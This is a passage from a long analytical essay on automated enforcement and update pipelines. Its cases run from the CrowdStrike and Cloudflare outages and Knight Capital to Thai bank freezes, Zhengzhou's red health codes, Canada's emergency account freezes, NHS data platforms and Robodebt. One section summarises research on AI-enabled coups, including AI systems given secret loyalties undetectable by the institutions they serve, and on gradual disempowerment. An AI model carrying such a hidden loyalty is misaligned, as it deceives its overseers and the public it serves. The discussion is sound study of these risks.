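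The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures both happened in the channel that updates the defence, not in the detection of attackers. CrowdStrike's update crashed 8.5 million computers, and a perfectly accurate detector with the same update channel would have crashed them too. Human review of alarms would not have helped, because no alarm preceded the damage.

Cloudflare's older traffic software was a partial exception. It kept running, but a fault in the update channel caused it to give every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked likely bots would have turned away large numbers of real people.

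Cloudflare failed again on 5 December. Its engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, and they released the main change in stages. A testing tool could not handle the change, so they turned the tool off through a different system that reaches every server within seconds. This exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of its web traffic. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident within three minutes.

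The engineers had turned the tool off with a kill switch that they had used successfully many times, but never on this type of rule. An operator therefore needs to test a kill switch on every kind of component it might have to stop. After the November outage, Cloudflare had promised more kill switches and safer distribution of configuration changes, but it had not finished making distribution safer.

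By May 2026 Cloudflare had completed the repairs it describes in *Code Orange*. It now releases most configuration changes in stages and automatically reverses them if monitoring shows a problem. A server that cannot read a new file keeps using the old one. If it has no old file, it lets traffic through unchecked or blocks it, depending on which Cloudflare considers less harmful for that service. Staff had relied on tools that ran on the network they needed to repair, so the company also created emergency access to 18 important internal services, and more than 200 people practised using it.

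Cloudflare says that these changes would have prevented both outages. This is easy to believe for the November outage, since the servers would have rejected the oversized file. The changes also affect who bears the risk. On at least one service, updates reach customers on the free plan first. This is sensible engineering, but those customers now test updates for everyone else without having chosen to.

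### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Financial markets had similar failures more than a decade earlier. On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund's program began selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint investigation by two US regulators, the program set its selling speed by recent trading volume, without regard to price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Within minutes the main US share index was down about 9% on the day. A five-second pause in the futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices recovered most of the fall in roughly 20 minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices, and regulators introduced the trading halts described earlier.

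The cause of this flash crash is still disputed. The futures exchange denied that the fund's order had caused it. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing fake orders that had contributed to the crash. The regulators' 2010 report had not mentioned him, so even a detailed official investigation can miss part of the cause.

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A technician had installed new trading code on seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a setting intended for the new code activated an old function that kept sending orders to buy and sell shares. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the error, but nobody treated them as alarms. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated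 the old function there too.

Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, but nobody checked that all eight servers had received it. Releasing code in stages gives little protection unless somebody checks each stage. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate controls, and a competitor took the company over the year after the incident. In 2014 the SEC adopted rules requiring exchanges and other central market systems to test their technology and report failures, but the rules did not cover brokers like Knight.

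### How Thai banks came to freeze merchants' money

Thailand's account freezes of September 2025 were a response to a serious fraud problem. Victims reported 24,500 scams in June 2025, with losses of 2.8 billion baht (about $85 million), according to The Nation's *Bank of Thailand to limit daily transfers to 50,000 baht* (2025). Scammers usually had victims send money to a mule account, then quickly moved it through others.

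Thai law requires holds on suspicious transactions to follow the money from one institution to the next. Under the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society's *Emergency Decree on Measures for the Prevention and Suppression of Technological Crimes* (2023), a bank that suspects an account, through its own monitoring or information from other institutions, must suspend the transaction and alert the institution that received the money next, according to the law firm LawPlus. A 2025 amendment simplified the procedure and let a new government centre trigger suspensions by sending banks a list of names, according to Mondaq's *Thailand amends emergency decree on technology crime*.

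Banks also exchange money trails through the Central Fraud Registry. The Bank of Thailand and the Thai Bankers' Association (2024) announced that banks would act against suspected people instead of single accounts. This made it harder for a criminal to switch to another account, but a mistake about one account could now affect all of a person's accounts.

Victims took about 20 hours on average to notice and report a scam, a central bank official said in Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025). By then the money had often moved several times, so investigators searched widely for what was left. If each account on a trail passes money to three others, the trail reaches 27 accounts after three steps and 243 after five. Shops are especially likely to be on a trail because they take money from many strangers.

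Scammers were also increasingly using stolen money to buy goods from honest online sellers and then reselling the goods for cash, according to the police in The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025). A seller might see only an ordinary payment for a refrigerator. Even a narrow hold could then leave the seller without the refrigerator or the money.

The police said that banks automatically froze accounts that suddenly received large sums from unusual sources, and the registry let banks share suspicions about accounts. In other cases, police officers ordered the freeze. It is less clear how much of each money trail a person checked before a bank held the money.

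Release was mostly manual. Owners had to phone a hotline, according to The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025). Officials then compared the account's transactions with normal use and checked watchlists for the owner. The central bank promised automatic release for innocent owners only after the public complained.

### From frozen accounts to cash-only shops

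Other problems made the freezes more frightening. On 1 September an incomplete overnight update left some accounts showing wrong balances. The Nation's *BoT Explains 'Negative' Bank Balances and Unfreezing Delays* (2025) reports that in separate cases the police had ordered banks to freeze more money than an account contained, which made the account show a negative balance. Customers who saw a negative balance could not easily tell whether it was a technical error or meant they had been accused of something.

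Complaints spread on social media over the weekend of 13 and 14 September. Khaosod English describes long queues at cash machines and shops with signs refusing transfers. A durian and seafood seller told the Bangkok Post that customers paid for 70–80% of her sales by transfer, and that she could not buy stock if a bank froze her account. The owner of an electronics shop stopped taking QR payments because there was no way to know which customers were genuine. Both traders appear in The Phuket News' *Lawmakers aim to end wrongful bank account freezes* (2025).

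Refusing transfers was a reasonable precaution for each seller, but every cash-only sign gave other people a reason to worry. This resembled a bank run, except that customers feared losing access to their money at a healthy bank. In January 2026 the central bank confirmed that fear of freezes had caused the unusual withdrawals and said that payments had returned to normal by October 2025, according to Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026).

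The ministry insisted that banks held only the suspect sum and that the rest of the account worked normally, but Thai Newsroom's *Merchants seen insisting of cash payment as account freezing spreads* (2025) reported that some people could not use their accounts at all. Both could be true, because people used the word "freeze" for several actions. A bank might hold one transfer, block an account after an unusual payment, obey a police order or suspend all of a suspect's accounts. One hospital doctor in Bangkok lost access to nine accounts, including those that received his salary, after a gang used his identity number to open an electronic wallet.

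Blocking a whole account can hurt a small business far more than holding only the suspect payment. If a food seller with 40,000 baht in the bank receives 500 baht from a suspect account, blocking the seller's whole account freezes about 80 times as much money as holding the payment, without recovering any more for the victim.

### Three million accounts or 10,000 a week

Some reports said millions of accounts were frozen, while the central bank gave a figure of about 10,000 a week. The larger figure is mostly a running total. The Nation reported in August 2025 that banks had suspended more than three million accounts as of July, before the September panic. At 10,000 a week, the September holds would have taken almost six years to reach that total.

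The total had reached 3.56 million by the end of March 2026, according to Thairath Online's *DE Ministry Cracks Down on Over 3.5 Million Horse Accounts* (2026) ("horse account" is the literal Thai term for a mule account). That is an increase of at most 560,000 in about eight months, or roughly 16,000 a week. This is similar to the September figure expressed as a weekly rate, though the two may not count the same things. The running total covers suspected mule accounts, while the September figure seems to include temporary holds on people further along the money trail.

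The weekly figure of about 10,000 suspensions covers 7 to 11 September and comes from The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Officials said this was not a significant increase, but the central bank had said a day earlier that wider tracing had led to more suspensions, according to The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025). Perhaps holds had risen only slightly but more of them fell on merchants. Thailand has about 66 million people, so 10,000 holds a week affect at most one person in 6,600. A small share of wrong or frightening actions was therefore enough to change how people paid across the country.

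The number of mistaken holds is much harder to establish. Officials reviewed just over 100 cases on 14 September and released 11. They said most of the others had a direct link to the money trail, but an honest merchant who sold something to a scammer would have that link too. Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025) reports that the same central bank official also said limits on verification had kept immediate releases to 11. The 11% is therefore a release rate, and the share of innocent people could have been much higher.

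The hotline figures have the same weakness. More than 1,300 people had asked for release, but only 300 had supplied the necessary information. Officials released about 10% of those, or roughly 30 people, which is just over 2% of everyone who asked. The other 1,000 may have included both criminals who gave up and shopkeepers who did not know what to send.

### Faster release and wider powers

On 15 September the central bank told banks to release innocent customers' money within four hours, or one working day at most, instead of three to seven days. Banks were to hold only the suspect sum and notify customers the same night by text message or banking app. Officials would review cases at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 7 p.m., and each review would take up to two hours. A merchant who just missed the 7 p.m. review could still wait about 18 hours, which would cover a night market's full trading hours.

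New guidelines took effect on 17 December. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues Mandatory Guidelines Enhancing Digital Fraud Controls* (2025) explains that banks must classify customers by their risk of being mules or victims and use data from several sources, including the registry, to look for suspicious transactions. They must also offer round-the-clock support, set clear timeframes for helping customers and tell the central bank about incidents that cause widespread harm. These requirements should make a repeat of September easier to notice. However, the law firm's summary mentions no limit on wrongful suspensions and no duty to publish how many occur.

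Later rules widened the power to freeze accounts. Since March 2026, the government centre can list someone just for appearing in an illegal flow of money, according to Thairath Online's *Royal Gazette Announces New Guidelines for Cybercrime Suppression Center* (2026). Banks must then suspend the person's transactions or close their accounts immediately. The centre can remove an innocent person from the list, but only after an investigation.

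In August 2026 the government moved further in the same direction with draft criteria described in Thairath Online's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts to Expedite Victims Refunds* (2026). Banks would suspend all of an identified mule's accounts at every bank and freeze high-risk accounts before any victim had reported a crime. Separate rules, due to take effect on 12 August, would let victims claim refunds from the anti-money-laundering office without waiting for a court order.

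Freezing before a report addresses the main weakness in the old system, which was its reliance on the victim to notice the fraud. If that takes 20 hours, shortening the bank's response by an hour helps little. But an early freeze rests on weaker evidence, so p in the break-even condition will probably fall while the harm from a wrong action rises. The September 2025 reforms had reduced that harm by limiting the hold to one sum. A government spokeswoman acknowledged that the new measures could affect innocent people and referred them to the same hotline as before.

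In September 2026, Thailand's central bank and 11 financial associations agreed on a framework that requires firms to consider how preventive measures affect legitimate customers, according to The Thaiger's *Bank of Thailand and lenders tighten customer checks against illicit money*.

The government's figures on benefits are hard to interpret. Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026) reports that between October 2025 and June 2026 the authorities closed more than 351,000 accounts, helped 862 victims and prevented losses of 82 million baht, or about 230 baht ($7) for each closed account. The 82 million probably covers only the victims whom officials helped directly and leaves out later scams that closing an account can prevent. The authorities also froze about 3.6 billion baht in assets, but that money has not necessarily been returned to victims.

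### Faster action than correction

The table compares how quickly each failure spread with how long people took to stop and repair it.

| Incident | Spread | Time to stop it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Minutes, on machines that were online | 78 minutes | About ten days |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Minutes | About three hours | Under six hours |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Seconds | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
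| Flash crash, 2010 | Minutes | A five-second pause, about 13 minutes after the sale began | About 20 minutes for most prices |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | As soon as the market opened | 45 minutes | Knight never recovered the money |
| Thailand, September 2025 | From bank to bank along money trails | Three to seven days per case, later cut to a day or less | Payments normal by October |

Recovery was quickest where one central change could undo the damage. Cloudflare replaced a file and restarted its servers, but CrowdStrike's customers had to repair machines one at a time, and Thai officials had to establish facts about each owner. An action that is easy to reverse once can therefore be very hard to reverse a hundred thousand times. Estimating C from a single wrong action leaves out the queue that forms when an automated system repeats the same mistake many times. Perrow's theory would predict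 this kind of cascade.

Two companies' mistakes reached so many organisations because those organisations relied on the same suppliers. An otherwise unrelated hospital and airline may both run Falcon. The shared registry and hotline connected Thailand's banks in a similar way. Knight's failure, by contrast, stayed mostly within one firm. The flash crash spread without a common supplier because many programs reacted to the same prices.

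More importantly, the software at CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Knight did something its owners did not want. Thailand's system, by contrast, mostly did what officials had asked and followed stolen money wherever it went, apart from the wrong balances. Engineers cannot fix Thailand's problem by correcting code, because somebody has to decide how far along the trail an innocent seller should bear the cost of a stranger's crime. The same decision arises in India, where police and banks also freeze accounts along money trails.

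Staged release could have helped in Thailand as well. Banks could have tried the wider tracing with one bank's customers, or followed the money one step further than before, and counted the wrong holds before continuing. Each stage would have to last long enough for mistakes to appear. A crashed computer is obvious within minutes, but the owner of a wrongly held payment may not notice until they try to pay a supplier several days later. The system tested also has to be the one that is rolled out, and HMRC's system lost its payroll check between the pilot and the rollout.

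Staged release delays protection, which is the argument against it. Suppose that holding back a new detection rule for an hour costs customers an expected $50,000 in successful attacks, and that a disastrous rule would cost $5 billion, nearly all of which a staged release would prevent. Waiting is then worthwhile if more than about one rule in 100,000 is disastrous. In its account, CrowdStrike explains in detail how one rule failed but does not say how many rules it had released safely, which an outsider would need to know to estimate how often rules are disastrous.

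## Arguments and case studies on who gains control

Thai officials froze honest traders' money while trying to catch thieves. Someone who wanted to freeze an opponent's money could have used the same lists and banks. Officials abused such powers long before computers, so the dispute is over whether a pipeline makes abuse easier by requiring fewer people to help.

### The argument from lost cooperation

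Keeping a thousand people out of a city used to take a lot of staff. Clerks compiled the names, police officers checked trains and hotels, and supervisors explained the order to them. Any of these people could refuse, work slowly, warn the targets or call a journalist. On 9 November 1989 Harald Jäger, an officer at a Berlin Wall crossing, opened the gates to a growing crowd without his superiors' permission, and the border regime collapsed that night.

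Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this history to AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and that AI able to do those jobs would remove that need. They describe three routes. A leader could staff institutions with AI systems personally loyal to them. Developers could give AI systems a secret loyalty that the institution's other members cannot detect. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattack.

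Their paper is about future systems that can replace people across most of a government. A detect-decide-act pipeline is far more limited, but it can replace the same people within one procedure.

An action could be much less likely to go ahead if it needs the help of more people. Suppose that each official whose help is needed has a 5% chance of refusing, that they decide independently, and that one refusal stops the action. The action then goes ahead 77% of the time with five officials (0.95^5), but only 8% of the time with fifty (0.95^50).

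Refusing an order protects people mainly when the person refusing is hard to replace or when others also refuse. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion told his men they could stay out of a massacre at Józefów in Poland. According to Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once, and the others carried out the killing. By contrast, a single clerk who talks to a journalist can expose an operation that everybody else supports. Leaks are therefore probably the more reliable protection, but an organisation weakens that protection each time it replaces a clerk with an automated system.

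*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a version of the argument in which people could lose influence over the state gradually, without anyone plotting it and without any single breakthrough in AI. States have had reasons to look after their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and those reasons weaken as AI takes over that work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection is fair for forecasts about whole societies, but it matters less for pipelines, since a government can automate a refusal at a turnstile with old technology.

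### The case for rules and logs

The opposing argument starts from the fact that officials can misuse their discretion. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky showed that teachers, police officers and welfare workers largely make policy themselves, because they have more cases than they can handle and nobody can supervise each decision. The discretion that lets a clerk ignore an unjust order also lets them lose the file of somebody they dislike. Before the 2012 election, Ariel White, Noah Nathan and Julie Faller emailed thousands of local election officials in the United States with questions about voting, and found that officials were less likely to answer when the sender had a Latino name.

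Software can apply one rule to everyone and record each decision. These records make it possible to investigate why two similar people got different results, which is hard to establish from a clerk's memory. Bribing a clerk also becomes less useful, because the clerk no longer decides the result.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, traces how Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines moved from officials who decided cases, to officials who filled in screens, to systems that decided most cases themselves. Front-line officials lost nearly all their discretion. Much of it moved to the designers, lawyers and programmers who turned the law into code, and few of the existing checks applied to them.

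The two arguments are partly compatible, because automation can reduce the petty power of many junior officials while increasing the power of a few senior ones. The rules constrain those senior officials only if they cannot bypass them, and the logs help only if somebody outside the group can read them, but neither condition held in Zhengzhou.

### Zhengzhou's red health codes

During the pandemic, Chinese cities and provinces ran phone apps that gave each person a coloured code. A green code allowed entry to public places. A red code marked a person as infected or a close contact, which meant quarantine and no access to shops, stations or trains. Guards and scanners across the country enforced the codes.

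In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Depositors from all over China began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. In June many depositors found that their health codes had turned red. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that this happened to 1,317 depositors, 446 of them in the city and 871 elsewhere. Chen explains in *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* that those elsewhere had scanned Zhengzhou venue codes that others had shared with them, perhaps to check whether it was safe to travel.

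Officials set these codes to the outcome they wanted, without any test result or contact record, so the pipeline acted without detecting anything. A more accurate test for the virus would not have protected any depositor. According to Chen, some people arrived with green codes that turned red only after someone had identified them as depositors with a grievance.

Very few people were responsible for giving depositors red health codes. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* names two senior officials in the city's epidemic control centre, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, who made the decision. Three others carried it out: two officials responsible for social stability and health code management, and a deputy manager at the city's big data company. Thousands of guards, drivers and shopkeepers then unknowingly enforced it. The pipeline still depended on their cooperation,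 but they no longer had to agree with the decision, because they could not tell a depositor's red code from a patient's and so had no reason to refuse.

The effects may also have gone further than the officials intended. One woman told Sixth Tone that the codes of four relatives on her household registration had turned red with hers. A depositor in the coastal city of Qingdao said that her Zhengzhou code turned red on 11 June and her Qingdao code a week later, although she had never left home. If the first change caused the second, Zhengzhou's false record had passed into Qingdao's system.

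The five people could trigger a red code, apparently without approval from anyone outside their chain of command. Each depositor could see the colour but not the reason for it or the name of the person responsible. Nobody the depositors could reach had both the authority to stop the action and a reason to do so. The city could undo a red code with almost no effort, but the depositors could not undo it themselves. Easy reversal also made little difference to depositors whom officials had already stopped from protesting.

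The victims exposed the abuse by complaining online and to reporters. The woman with four affected relatives said that all five codes turned green again on 14 June, the day the story received intensive coverage. The city's discipline authorities announced an investigation that week and published its results the following Wednesday. They dismissed Feng from Party and government posts, and gave Zhang a demotion and a serious warning. Of the other three, two received a demerit and one a serious demerit.

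These were internal punishments, and a lawyer told Sixth Tone that police or supervisory bodies would have to investigate further before anyone could establish legal liability. The announcement also did not explain how the officials had obtained the fused data in this case, the banks' customer records, without which they could not have known whose codes to change.

The investigation also provides some evidence in favor of logs. Investigators could state exactly how many codes had changed and how many of the people were in the city, probably because the system had recorded it. With paper orders and verbal instructions, they might never have known. But the records helped only after national attention had forced someone to examine them.

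### The codes that turned red again in July

About two weeks after the punishments, more depositors reported red codes. Sixth Tone interviewed nine from different provinces for *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). One, a homemaker in Shandong, found her code red at 6 a.m. on 8 July, called the Zhengzhou hotline two hours later and saw the code turn green within minutes. One depositor said that around 400 had planned to arrive in Zhengzhou that day. A person in Shenzhen claimed that the authorities there had taken him to a quarantine centre because of his code.

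Zhengzhou's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during an upgrade the previous night and said it had fixed them by 8 a.m. The homemaker's story fits this explanation as well as it fits deliberate targeting, since her code changed at about that time. But a random fault would be unlikely to single out depositors at the same four banks. The upgrade may have restored an old list. If so, the mistake was honest, but the city had kept its list of depositors for weeks after punishing the people who had used it.

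Officials could deal with the protest without health codes. On 10 July, depositors gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, and men in plain clothes dragged and beat them on camera. The footage spread around the world, and the next day the authorities announced that they would start repaying smaller depositors. It took many men to do by force what five people had done with a database. This comparison supports the argument from lost cooperation better than any available statistic, although it covers only one city and the repayments may have been planned before the violence.

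The depositors also had an advantage over most targets because they could compare codes in group chats. If one person in a thousand had a red code by mistake, fewer than one of 400 depositors should have one, so dozens at once would obviously be deliberate. A critic targeted alone cannot make this comparison. In November 2021, the human rights lawyer Xie Yang said his code had turned red as he tried to fly to Shanghai to visit the mother of a jailed citizen journalist. He believed officials had done it on purpose, but with only one case he could not rule out an error.

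### Canada's frozen accounts

In January and February 2022, truck drivers and others protesting pandemic rules blocked several border crossings and streets in Ottawa. On 14 February, the government declared a public order emergency, the first use of the Emergencies Act since it passed in 1988. The government issued an economic order the next day, which remained in force until 23 February.

Justice Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) required banks, insurers, fundraising sites and other financial firms to stop dealing with any "designated person", defined as anyone engaged "directly or indirectly" in the prohibited protests. The firms had to check continually whether they held such a person's property and report any they held to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or the intelligence service without delay. Nobody could sue them for complying. The order has no section on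 notifying customers or hearing appeals.

The published totals differ slightly because different bodies counted different things.

| Source of the count | Frozen | Value in Canadian dollars |
|---|---|---|
| RCMP | At least 257 accounts | Not given |
| Finance minister, as of 21 February | About 280 products, including credit cards | 7.9 million |
| Public inquiry, citing the finance department | About 290 accounts | About 8 million |
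| Six largest banks | 180 accounts | Not given |
| Credit unions | 10 accounts | Under 0.5 million |

According to the minister's answer on openparliament.ca, a single payment processor accounted for $3.8 million of the total. The rest averages roughly $15,000 per product. *No one's auto insurance was suspended under the Emergencies Act* (Gambrill, 2023) quotes the inquiry as saying that fewer people than accounts were affected. One police update listed 57 people or organisations with 240 accounts, about four each.

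Most names came from Ottawa and Ontario police, who identified people and trucks downtown, and the RCMP passed the names to financial firms. The House of Commons finance committee heard that the information could include a person's sex, height and previous dealings with the police, and whether they were a suspect or a witness in other crimes. Banks then searched for the names with the software they already used for international sanctions, as their association's lawyer, Angelina Mason, explained in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #18 for Declaration of Emergency*. About 175 of the large banks' 180 freezes came from these lists. The banks found the rest through their own monitoring for unusual activity.

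People did most of the detection, the decision was partly automated, and only the search was fully automated. Many Canadians believed banks were freezing the accounts of people who had given $25 to the protest. A representative of the credit unions called such stories hyperbole, and Mason said banks did not rely on leaked donor lists.

### What Canada's order left out

Before the order, police who wanted to freeze an account normally had to apply to a court. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *FINA Committee Meeting* (2022), Mason confirmed that banks had acted without court orders and had received only verbal guidance on applying the rules. She knew of no bank that had declined to freeze an account after receiving a name. Unlike most sanctions law, the order did not state who decides on adding or removing names or what exceptions apply.

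A freeze on a joint account also blocked the money of a spouse who had stayed at home. Mason said that the banks had asked for humanitarian exceptions and that the government was still considering them when it revoked the order. The finance department told the committee that it had advised banks to use their judgment so that child support payments would continue. Both accounts may be accurate, but whether a parent received a payment would have depended on how the bank understood its conversation with the department.

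Customers who thought there had been a mistake had no clear place to complain. Mason said that it was logical for someone on a police list to contact the RCMP, but the RCMP told the same committee that it sent people to their banks, because the banks had the authority to release the money. Some people got their accounts back by proving that they had left the area, and banks began releasing money on 21 February. Mason said that a note of the freeze would stay in the customer's file, and that its effect on the relationship would depend on the bank.

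The RCMP could in effect trigger a freeze by giving a bank a name, although the bank formally made the decision. The police, the banks and the finance department could see the freezes, while the public learned the totals afterwards. Parliament could have ended the measures but voted on 21 February to confirm them. The government ended them two days later. Customers had to get the freezes lifted themselves, while two organisations each said the other was responsible.

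Human discretion did limit the harm in some ways. The order also applied to vehicle insurance, but the RCMP never sent its lists to insurers because, according to Gambrill, officers realised that protesters with uninsured trucks could not legally drive home. The order's wording was also broad enough to cover many more people, yet the banks found only about five accounts on their own. Software that applied "directly or indirectly" literally to every payment record might have frozen thousands. But staff who do not want discretion will rarely refuse a list, and the credit unions' representative said that nobody wanted the power to choose and that his members preferred a definite list.

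The freezes may have worked. RCMP officers testified that some people went home or stayed there because they feared for their accounts. But police were clearing the streets at the same time, so the officers' testimony cannot show how much the freezes added. In the first two days, before anyone knew how narrow the measures were, credit unions heard that customers were starting to make large withdrawals, which suggests a side effect also seen in Thailand.

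The public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold for declaring an emergency, as CTV News' *9 things you might have missed in the emergencies act inquiry report* recounts, but a federal judge disagreed in 2024. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the judge's decision in *2026 FCA 6*, published on 16 January 2026. It found that the government had no reasonable grounds for declaring the emergency and called the economic order's implementation "ad hoc and fraught with confusion". The order breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches because it made firms hand over customers' financial information without a warrant or proper procedures. Canadian Lawyer's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association, et al* notes that the RCMP had needed only a "bare belief" about a person.

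That ruling is not final. On 22 October, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups (*Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*, 2026). Written arguments continue until May 2027, and the court has not set a hearing date.

### Shared data platforms and a single supplier

Zhengzhou's officials needed a list of bank customers, and Canada's police needed access to bank records. A platform that already combines such records removes the need for someone to hand them over. Two large projects have raised this concern, and the software company Palantir has an important role in both.

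In November 2023, NHS England awarded a Palantir-led group the contract for its Federated Data Platform, worth up to £330 million over seven years. The platform brings together waiting lists, operating theatre schedules, bed occupancy and other records that hospitals hold in separate systems. Each hospital trust has its own version and controls its own data, and NHS England has a national version. Staff use the platform to fill cancelled operating slots and plan discharges. Under the contract, Palantir processes data on the NHS's instructions and may not use it for its own purposes.

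Critics, including the British Medical Association, fear that a government could later use the platform for immigration enforcement or policing. The platform is not known to have been used this way, but there is a precedent from before it existed. In the first eleven months of 2016, the Home Office made more than 8,000 requests to NHS Digital, which then held national patient data, for help in tracing people for immigration purposes. NHS Digital traced more than 5,800 of them. The government narrowed the arrangement in 2018 after MPs and doctors objected. This function creep happened with ordinary databases, and the staff who answered each request did not prevent it.

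Function creep has gone further in the United States. An executive order of 20 March 2025 told federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another and called for "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated aim was to find waste, fraud and abuse, but agencies soon used joined records for immigration enforcement. That year immigration officials asked the tax authority for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August it supplied about 47,000. A federal judge blocked the arrangement in November because the law protects tax records. People had given those addresses to pay tax, some on the understanding that the tax authority would keep them confidential.

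The government also expanded SAVE, a system for checking immigration status, so that states could search it in bulk using Social Security numbers. Texas ran its list of more than 18 million voters through it and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens". Counties then wrote to those people, who had 30 days to prove their citizenship or lose their registration. In Travis County, officials found that about a quarter of the 97 people on their list had already shown proof of citizenship to another state agency. Noncitizens made up at most about one in 6,600 registered voters, so even a very small false positive rate would flag many citizens.

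Some of the most serious fears remain unproven. In 2025 news reports suggested that the government was building a single master database on all Americans with Palantir's help, which the company denied. In January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that a member of the government's cost-cutting team at the Social Security Administration had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to match records against voter rolls. The filing did not establish that the group had received any data, but it showed that officials had lost track of what their own staff were doing with the records, a failure on the second of the four questions.

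The answers for the two projects differ most on who has to undo a mistake.

| Question | NHS platform | Joined US federal records |
|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger an action? | Hospital staff, for care and scheduling | Immigration officers, election officials and others who receive the data |
| Who can see it? | The trust and NHS England, through access logs | Mainly the agencies, until a letter or an officer arrives |
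| Who can stop it? | The trust, NHS England, ministers and the data protection regulator | Courts, Congress and the agencies themselves |
| Who must undo it? | Usually the hospital | Often the person affected, within a deadline |

Relying on a single supplier such as Palantir gives that company a different kind of power, even if it never misuses data. Once hospitals have built their daily routines on its software and trained their staff to use it, leaving becomes expensive. If a replacement would cost £100 million and take two years, the supplier can ask for nearly that much extra at renewal before the NHS is better off leaving. A right to end the contract, like a kill switch, is worth little unless another system is ready to take over. The supplier's mistakes can also reach every customer at once, as CrowdStrike's did.

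A single supplier can sometimes restrain a government by refusing to build a feature, but it has a commercial reason to agree, and citizens cannot vote it out. Buying from several suppliers makes it easier to leave any one of them. It also means that more people have to agree to an abuse, which is similar to the protection that Davidson and colleagues think AI would remove. However, it makes the records harder to combine, so a hospital would lose some of the benefit it wanted from the platform.

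### What a few cases can prove

The well-documented Zhengzhou case proves that a handful of officials can turn a public health pipeline against people who pose no health risk. It cannot show how often this happens, because it became known only after hundreds of victims noticed a pattern and national media reported it. Abuses that drew less attention would not be in the record, nor would cases in which a rule or a log deterred an official who wanted to misuse a system, so the record is missing evidence for both sides.

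The cases also differ in how much the abuse needed automation. In Canada it needed very little, because clerks at six banks could have looked up 57 names by hand in an afternoon. The sanctions software mainly saved them time. The courts objected to the declaration of an emergency and the lack of legal safeguards, and both problems would have existed without the software. The NHS's disclosures to the Home Office also needed little automation. Canada is therefore weak evidence that automation concentrates power, but good evidence that people in the loop may comply when the law tells them to and protects them from lawsuits.

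The Zhengzhou case is much stronger evidence. Chinese local governments have long sent officers to intercept people on their way to complain, but stopping 871 people in their home towns would have required help from police across the country. The health code system did the job automatically. Even here, the technology was only part of the cause, because the officials faced no independent court or elected opposition. Officials in a city with both would have taken a greater risk by abusing the same software. Israel's phone tracking was more intrusive, but judges and an auditor were examining it within months.

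A better test would compare many pipelines by how often people use them to act when the system has detected nothing. In Zhengzhou, a search for red health codes with no matching test or contact record should have listed the depositors on the first day. The software could also have blocked red codes that lacked such a record, which would have forced the officials to falsify a medical document and probably to involve a doctor or a laboratory. Designers can choose whether a pipeline requires other people's cooperation. If an operator published the number of manual overrides each month and let an outside auditor sample them, researchers would have a rate to consider alongside the scandals.

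## Inquiries, court rulings and legal duties

Operators rarely publish such figures voluntarily, but courts and public inquiries can make them hand over internal records, usually years after the harm. The fullest account obtained this way covers Robodebt, the system Australia used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received.

### How Robodebt turned a year's pay into a debt

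Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The welfare department had the fortnightly income people reported, while the tax office had totals from their employers, often for a whole year. Murphy (2021) explains in the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that software divided each total evenly into fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person did not explain the gap, the system treated the difference as undeclared earnings.

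In a simplified example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, A$26,000 in all. She then leaves work to study and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight.

Spreading A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives her an averaged income of A$1,000 in each. On that income, her fortnightly benefit should have been

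500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

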